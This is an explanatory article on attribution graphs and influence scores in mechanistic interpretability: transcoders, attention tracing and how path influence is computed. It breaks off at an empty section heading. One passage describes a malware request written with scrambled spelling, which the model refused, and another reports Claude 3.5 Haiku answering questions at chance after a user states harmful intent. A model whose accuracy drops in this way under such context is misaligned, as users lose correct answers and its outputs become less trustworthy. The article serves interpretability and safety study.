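# Attribution graphs and influence-flow explanations of language models: what they measure and how they compare with baselines

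## Background: circuits, features and experiments on a model's internals

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output. Its nodes are parts of the model's computation, such as the words of the prompt and the internal units active on it. Each arrow from one node to another has a number that measures the first node's effect on the second. The current method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computation. Such explanations are needed because people design a network's training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

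### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits determines how many times likelier one is than the other, so many experiments use this "logit difference" to measure the model's behavior.

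The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, then after $L$ layers the stream holds

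$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two kinds of component in layer $k$. Because this is a plain sum, it makes sense to ask how much any single component contributed.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel. A head carries information from the residual stream at one token position to the stream at another. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's attention pattern, which determines the positions it draws on, is separable from the computation of what it carries over. Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given and trace only the information that flows through them.

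The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The results of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Transformers also rescale the vectors between the attention and MLP steps, which is called normalization. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

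### From neurons to features

Most neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity, so they are less convenient units for an explanation than they first appear. Neurons that respond to a single concept do exist but seem to be rare. Such a neuron might be active whenever the text mentions the color blue, stay near zero otherwise, and push the output towards blue-related words.

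The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks trained on artificial data. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept appears only rarely. One of the toy models had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so each one is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers now dispute whether this makes neurons useless for studying circuits, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the view that it does not.

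Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the smearing. An SAE is a separate network that learns to reproduce one of the model's internal vectors, $h$, by way of a much longer vector $z$ whose entries are nearly all zero:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ outputs no negative values, and $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$. Training pushes the copy $\hat{h}$ towards the original $h$. The common version also penalizes the total size of $z$, so that only a few entries are active at once. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. To learn what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look at the passages where it is most active.

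A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target: it takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this helps with tracing. An SAE describes a state of the model, so tracing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it still requires working through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, and the link between two transcoder features can be calculated as a simple product. One feature they found in GPT-2 small responds most directly to the word fragments "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and so appears to track Polish and similar surnames.

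Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled together 50 of each from the same layer of a model and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small, however, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

Most attribution graphs use a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers.

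All of these are incomplete imitations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues also report that two SAEs trained identically except for the random seed often share fewer than half of their features. A set of features is therefore one workable way to divide up the computation, and other ways may work just as well.

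### What a circuit is

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's connected parts that someone proposes as responsible for a behavior. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the possible nodes.

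Researchers use the word "circuit" loosely. A circuit's nodes may be attention heads, neurons or features. The behavior it explains may be a whole task, represented by a set of prompts, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, or the model's answer to a single prompt, as in an attribution graph.

### Ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by interfering with the model and observing the output. Ablation, one such test, overwrites part of the model with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, because later components may rely on the part's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserved the sentence structure and erased the information about which person was which.

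When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behavior to collapse. Other heads, which normally do not move the name, did so after the ablation. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was not contributing to the behavior.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

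1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of every MLP.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one MLP with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for each MLP in turn.

If replacing an MLP's output moves the answer towards "Paris", that MLP was carrying information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the replacement doesn't reveal parts of the model that deal only with the language or the type of question. Ablation would have disturbed those parts too.

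The direction of copying also matters. Copying Louvre values into the Colosseum run shows which parts the model needs to keep answering "Rome", while copying Colosseum values into the Louvre run shows which parts are enough to restore that answer. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one is enough to bring it back. If the answer requires both components, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't help. Testing one component at a time in only one direction can therefore miss components of the circuit.

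### Two scores for a circuit

Two numbers summarize how a circuit does under ablation. Let $m$ be a measure of the behavior, such as the average logit difference. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model $M$, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every node is ablated, and $m(C)$ for its value when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

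$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The second formula is the first applied to the rest of the model, $M \setminus C$, with the circuit ablated. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is awkward because a lower score means a more complete circuit, but it is still used in later work such as *RelP* (2025), which presents a newer method for finding circuits.

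A model might have an average logit difference of 3.5, which falls to 0.5 when everything is ablated, 2.9 when only the circuit is kept, and 0.8 when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. Subtracting the fully ablated score matters because the average values that replace ablated activations still carry some information about the task. Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.14.

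Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that push against the correct name, and a circuit that leaves such heads out can outperform the full model, which puts its faithfulness above 1. A circuit can also do well on one score and badly on the other. If a model has two redundant routes to an answer and the circuit contains only one, its faithfulness may be 1. Its completeness will then also be close to 1, which is very bad, because the other route still produces the answer when the circuit is removed.

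Older papers define faithfulness and completeness differently. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap in logit difference between the model and the circuit. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%. Their completeness criterion was stricter and required the circuit and model to remain similar after removing any subset of the circuit's nodes from both. Removing random subsets left the two close, but a search for damaging subsets found gaps of up to 3.09.

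### From hand-found circuits to attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working back from the output through a long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this step. ACDC starts at the output and tests each connection in turn, removing it permanently if the model's predictions barely change without it. On one test task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

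Patching was slow because every connection needed its own run of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect by multiplying the gradient of the output measure with respect to an internal value by the change that patching would make to that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used these estimates to score every connection and keep the top *k*. The method assumes that effects are proportional to the change, which may not hold in a nonlinear network.

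These methods found circuits made of heads, MLPs and the connections between them, but did not show what those parts were doing. In 2024 Marks and colleagues applied gradient estimates to SAE features instead. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes were error terms, which bundle together everything the SAE failed to reproduce at a given place. Marks and colleagues warned against comparing these error terms with single neurons. In the same year Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits in GPT-2 small.

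Anthropic's attribution graphs followed in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues combined cross-layer transcoders with nodes for the reconstruction error and a procedure for pruning the graph. They applied the method to their 18-layer research model and, in a companion paper, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library, circuit-tracer, and a web page where anyone can generate a graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset and a custom measure.

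The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removed nine tenths of the nodes while losing only 20% of the behavior explained, as measured on the graph itself. A person can then label the remaining features and build an explanation from them, all without changing the model to test whether the explanation is right. Because the software can produce a pruned graph for any prompt, having one doesn't show that the result is more than chance. Barez and colleagues count missing baselines among the field's persistent weaknesses, and they advise testing a proposed set of components against random sets of the same size.

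## Direct effects: how the nodes and edges are computed

Researchers build an attribution graph in two stages. They first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a large body of text, once for each model. Then, for each prompt, they rewrite the model in terms of the CLT's features and calculate how much each part of the computation adds to each later part. Ameisen and colleagues took the core logic from the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues and extended it to features that write to several layers.

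### Training the features

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at one token position as it enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and let $y^\ell$ be that MLP's output. The CLT has a separate set of features for each layer, with activations

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is the direction in the stream that one feature reads. Multiplying it by $x^\ell$ gives the feature's pre-activation. The JumpReLU function leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then approximates the MLP's output using the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

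$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

A feature in layer 3 therefore has one output vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ stands for all the output vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. The first term penalizes inaccurate copies and the second penalizes activity. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, so the second term works roughly like a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how quickly it levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Without the length of the output vectors in the formula,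 training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors, which would leave the output unchanged.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take over 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Transcoders that write only to their own layer are easier to train and can also supply the nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to find feature circuits in the Qwen3 models.

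### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The replacement model uses the CLT's output in place of every MLP's output and runs attention as usual. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% match with the 18-layer model, mentioned earlier, only on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out confident predictions makes the test harder, and leaving out wrong ones probably makes it easier, so 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. The models disagree partly because an inaccurate output in an early layer changes the input to later features, which then receive vectors unlike any they were trained on, and the errors compound.

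The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three changes to get a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on that prompt, then hold fixed its attention patterns and its normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to rescale them. They also add back the error $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and token position, so that each MLP output exactly matches the original model's.

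The local replacement model's activations and logits now match the original's exactly. They would match for any transcoder, however bad, because the error term corrects whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the match is no evidence that the features describe the original mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

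### The four types of node

The graph describes this local model and contains:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt, which stands for the token's initial vector;
- a feature node for each feature at each position where it is active, so a feature active on two tokens has two nodes;
- error nodes, which hold the differences $e^\ell$ between the true MLP outputs and the reconstructions;
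- a logit node for each of the likeliest next tokens. By default, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues includes the top ten, or fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and logit nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because their values come from a subtraction rather than from a computation that the features describe. Tracing backwards through the graph therefore stops at an error node.

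### The weight of an edge

The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's pre-activation for each unit of that activation, if no other node changes. Written out in full,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

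The sum runs over the layers to which the source writes before the target reads. For each layer, the formula takes the vector the source writes, follows it to the target's layer and token position, and measures how far it points in the direction the target reads. The formula for embedding and error nodes is similar, but uses the node's own vector in place of the activation and output vectors.

The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives relating every number in one vector to every number in another. An ordinary Jacobian would include every way a change at the source affects the stream at the target, including through changes to the MLPs and attention patterns in between. The triangle marks a version with stopped gradients, in which the software treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants during the backward pass.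 Stopping gradients at the MLP outputs makes the effect direct, since any route through an MLP would pass through other nodes. Treating the attention patterns and denominators as constants makes the effect linear.

Only two kinds of step remain at each layer. The vector stays unchanged at its token position, or an attention head moves it to another position. The head multiplies the vector by the attention weight for those two positions and by the head's OV matrix, which determines what the head carries over. Multiplying the steps along a route gives that route's contribution, and the Jacobian is the sum of the contributions from all routes. An edge between features on different tokens may therefore combine contributions from many heads.

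Hanna and colleagues note that one backward pass from a target gives the exact weights of all its incoming edges. The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. With 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would have about 1,760 feature nodes and need roughly that many passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that influence it most.

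### Why the incoming edges add up

In the local replacement model, the residual stream at the target's position and layer is the total of everything that earlier nodes have written, each part carried along its frozen routes. Let $r_{s \to t}$ be the part that comes from node $s$. The target's pre-activation $u_t$ is the product of this total with the direction that the target reads, and the product can be split term by term:

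$$u_t = W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \cdot \sum_s r_{s \to t} = \sum_s W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \cdot r_{s \to t} = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Any bias terms in the model or transcoder add a constant. Without the error nodes, the parts would not add up to the model's actual residual stream.

For example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and incoming edges of 2.4, 1.1, −0.8 and 0.3, the last from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum of these edges, 3.0, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 3.0. If the source of the 1.1 edge were absent and nothing else changed, the activation would fall to 1.9, a drop equal to the edge weight. If the source of the 2.4 edge were absent instead, the pre-activation would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall by 3.0, to 0.

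For one prompt, with attention and normalization held fixed, the pre-activation of a later feature therefore depends linearly on the activations of earlier features. The step from pre-activation to activation is not linear, and the original model's response to a change isn't either, since altering a feature there can also alter where heads attend and how vectors are rescaled. An edge weight measures one node's contribution to another on this prompt. Whether it also predicts the effect of an intervention has to be tested separately.

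Edges can be negative. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph for this prompt, basketball-related features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

Weights also vary between prompts, even for the same two features, because the source's activation and the attention patterns vary. The component that stays the same is the connection between two features at the same position through the residual stream alone, before multiplying by the activation. Ameisen and colleagues tried using these fixed connections to draw one graph for all prompts, but found that many of the strongest ones were meaningless because they joined features that are never active together.

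An edge is direct only relative to the chosen nodes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces this chain with layer 1 features that write directly to the later layers. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but it does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the single-layer graph does. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT graph's direct edge misdescribes the model's computation.

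### What frozen attention leaves out

With attention patterns frozen, the graph cannot show why heads attend to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their main example, where the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend.

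In other cases the missing part is nearly the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to the output. These edges correctly show what the model copied, but not why it attended to that token, which is presumably because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier methods could explain induction in small attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might be a step backward.

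Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the "B" token and shows nothing about 1945 being the right year. A reader who did not know the question could not tell from such a graph whether the model had used any knowledge of history.

The experiments that Ameisen and colleagues use to check their graphs don't reveal this gap, because they also hold attention patterns at their original values. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The remaining prompts include failures of every kind, not only those due to attention.

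### Suppressed features and error nodes

A second gap is that the graph leaves out inactive features. These have $a_s = 0$, so the edge formula makes all their outgoing edges zero. Yet a feature's inactivity can explain an output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invented an answer about someone it had no information on, one would need to know what turned the "can't answer" features off, but the graph doesn't include those features.

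Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it is relevant, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when researchers can think of a suitable contrasting prompt. But it requires a hypothesis, and one of the method's main attractions is that researchers can start without one.

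An attribution graph explains little when error nodes carry most of the information. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained refusal-related features at the start of the reply, but they could not be traced back to anything in the request. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. Unusual inputs are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand, so this weakness matters more than its frequency on ordinary text suggests.

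### Explaining where attention goes

Anthropic addressed the attention problem four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the way a head computes its attention scores, which the softmax function then turns into the attention pattern. Each score depends on two vectors: the residual stream $x_q$ at the position that receives information (the query) and the stream $x_k$ at the position that may supply it (the key). If each vector is approximately a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ multiplied by their activations, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

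$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

$W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. Additional terms for biases and reconstruction errors make the sum exact. A large positive term means that this pair of features increases attention to the key position, while a negative term reduces it.

Explaining an edge also requires knowing which attention heads carried it. This is hard with transcoder features, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses a single layer and its attention component is a simple sum over that layer's heads. However, edges that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder, but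 errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text had high attention scores both because "Sally" is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only as inputs to the attention scores of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. To get this result, they had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when a few stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

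In the World War II question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. It remained unclear how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

In a third, more surprising case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both times, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carried that input. One group attended to "banana" when the color fit and another when it didn't. An edge weight summed over all heads would have hidden this difference. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer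 from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains attention scores, but this does not fully explain attention. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token largely because the others scored low. The relevant negative terms are available, but researchers have to look for them by hand.

### The harm-pressure study

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), a collection of preliminary results, applied the same technique to a safety-related behavior. Researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement that the user intended to do harm came before each question.

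The threatening context does not seem to have changed which answer the model represented as true, since the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of the questions. The attention heads no longer attended reliably to the right option, as they would have if they had selected it as usual and a later layer had reversed the answer.

The feature pairs suggested a different explanation. A "refuse-and-redirect" feature on the query side interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. The refuse-and-redirect feature is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. In one of the heads that select answers, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. It interfered with the usual preference for the correct answer and left the two options with similar attention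 scores. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

This is good evidence that the feature is involved, and an attribution graph with frozen attention could not have provided it. The account is incomplete, though, because suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy. It should also have done so if harm detection there were the whole cause. Adding the feature to the wrong option did raise accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers. It also found that reconstruction errors interacted with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways it could not explain.

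### Later work on attention

Explanations of attention on one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined the multiple-choice head on a broad sample of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. The head seems to copy whatever earlier content is relevant to what comes next, such as the right label in a classification task. Another head links the two tokens into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested them all, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

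Anthropic's interpretability team has since given less priority to decomposing whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Others have continued to add attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a Fudan University team's graphs, which have an extra type of node for attention. Anyone can generate these graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

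A blog post of November 17, 2026 takes the idea of replacement furthest. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, replaces all of GPT-2's layers with three kinds of transcoder: one for the MLPs, one for the information that heads carry, and one for the queries and keys that determine where they attend. The query-key version learns separate features for the two sides, with about 10 to 20 active per token. For each head $h$ it reconstructs a query $\hat{q}_{t,h}$ at position $t$ and a key $\hat{k}_{s,h}$ at position $s$, and calculates the score as

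$$\hat{S}_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat{q}_{t,h} \cdot \hat{k}_{s,h}}{8}.$$

Since the query and the key are both sums over features, this score again splits into a sum over pairs of features. Training fits these features to the attention patterns, whereas the autoencoder features in the method of Kamath and colleagues only have to reproduce the residual stream. An earlier post, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, explains that most variation in attention scores is among low scores that the softmax turns into almost zero, so a dictionary trained to copy queries and keys in full would use much of its capacity on differences that have almost no effect. The reconstructed patterns are still approximations, so a graph that matched the original model exactly would need error terms for attention as well as for the MLPs.

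## Influence: adding up the paths to the output

An edge in an attribution graph covers a single step. An early feature with almost no direct effect on the output may still matter a great deal because it activates a second feature, which activates a third, which raises the logit. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give every node an influence score that combines all the paths from that node to the output. Researchers use these scores to decide which nodes to keep when pruning a graph and to estimate how much of the computation the features account for.

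### A small example

The graph below is invented and small enough to work out by hand. It has one token $T$, one error node $E$, three features and one output logit $Y$.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| $T \to F_1$ | 4 | 1 |
| $F_1 \to F_2$ | 3 | 0.75 |
| $E \to F_2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| $F_1 \to F_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $F_2 \to Y$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| $F_3 \to Y$ | −2 | 0.333 |
| $F_1 \to Y$ | 1 | 0.167 |

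The last column gives each edge's share, which is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all weights into the same target. The weights into $Y$ have absolute values 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, so the edge from $F_2$ has a share of 3/6.

Suppose the features have no biases and use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature's activation is then the sum of its incoming edges: 4 for $F_1$, 4 for $F_2$ and 2 for $F_3$. The logit is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. $F_3$ lowers it, while $F_2$ and the direct edge from $F_1$ raise it.

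### Calculating influence

The calculation starts from the shares in the last column. They form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r \to t}|}.$$

Every row sums to 1, except the rows for tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs and so contain only zeros.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from $F_1$ through $F_2$ to $Y$, for instance, has a strength of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. $A$ itself lists the strengths of all one-edge paths. Multiplying $A$ by itself adds up the two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three edges, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum:

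$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward, so no path can go on forever and the series stops after a finite number of terms. The formula on the right gives the same answer without calculating each power.

For the example, the row of $B$ that belongs to $Y$ breaks down as follows:

| Node | Paths of 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | Influence on $Y$ |
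|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0 | 0.167 | 0.708 | 0.875 |
| $F_1$ | 0.167 | 0.708 | 0 | 0.875 |
| $F_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $F_3$ | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| $E$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

$F_1$ gets 0.167 from its direct edge, 0.375 from the path through $F_2$ and 0.333 from the path through $F_3$.

A real graph usually has several logit nodes. A node's influence score is then the average of its entries in the logit rows of $B$, weighted by the probability $p_y$ that the model gives each token:

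$$\text{influence}(v) = \frac{\sum_y p_y\, B_{y,v}}{\sum_y p_y}.$$

In the Michael Jordan example, the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65% and "football" about 2%, so influence on "basketball" counts roughly thirty times as much as influence on "football". If a feature raises one and lowers the other, both effects add to its influence.

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at $Y$ and repeatedly moves from the current node to one of its inputs, with probability equal to that input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node. Walks from $Y$ pass through $F_1$ 87.5% of the time. The scores of all the nodes add up to more than 1 (2.71 in the example), because one walk passes through several nodes. The scores of $T$ and $E$, the nodes where walks end, add up to exactly 1.

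The separate powers of $A$ also show how long the paths are. In the example, the average path from the token to the output has 2.8 edges. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for an analogy prompt about capitals and found an average path length of 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

The pseudocode in the appendix of *Circuit Tracing* contains an error, so anyone implementing the score should follow the definition above instead. The pseudocode defines $A$ with targets in the rows, then multiplies $B$ by the column of logit weights as if the rows were sources. Logit nodes have no outgoing edges, so the calculation as printed would give every node a score of zero. Transposing $B$ before the multiplication fixes this. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same influence calculation to diffusion models (models that generate data by gradually removing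 noise), puts sources in the rows and so needs no transpose.

### Why influence and ablation can disagree

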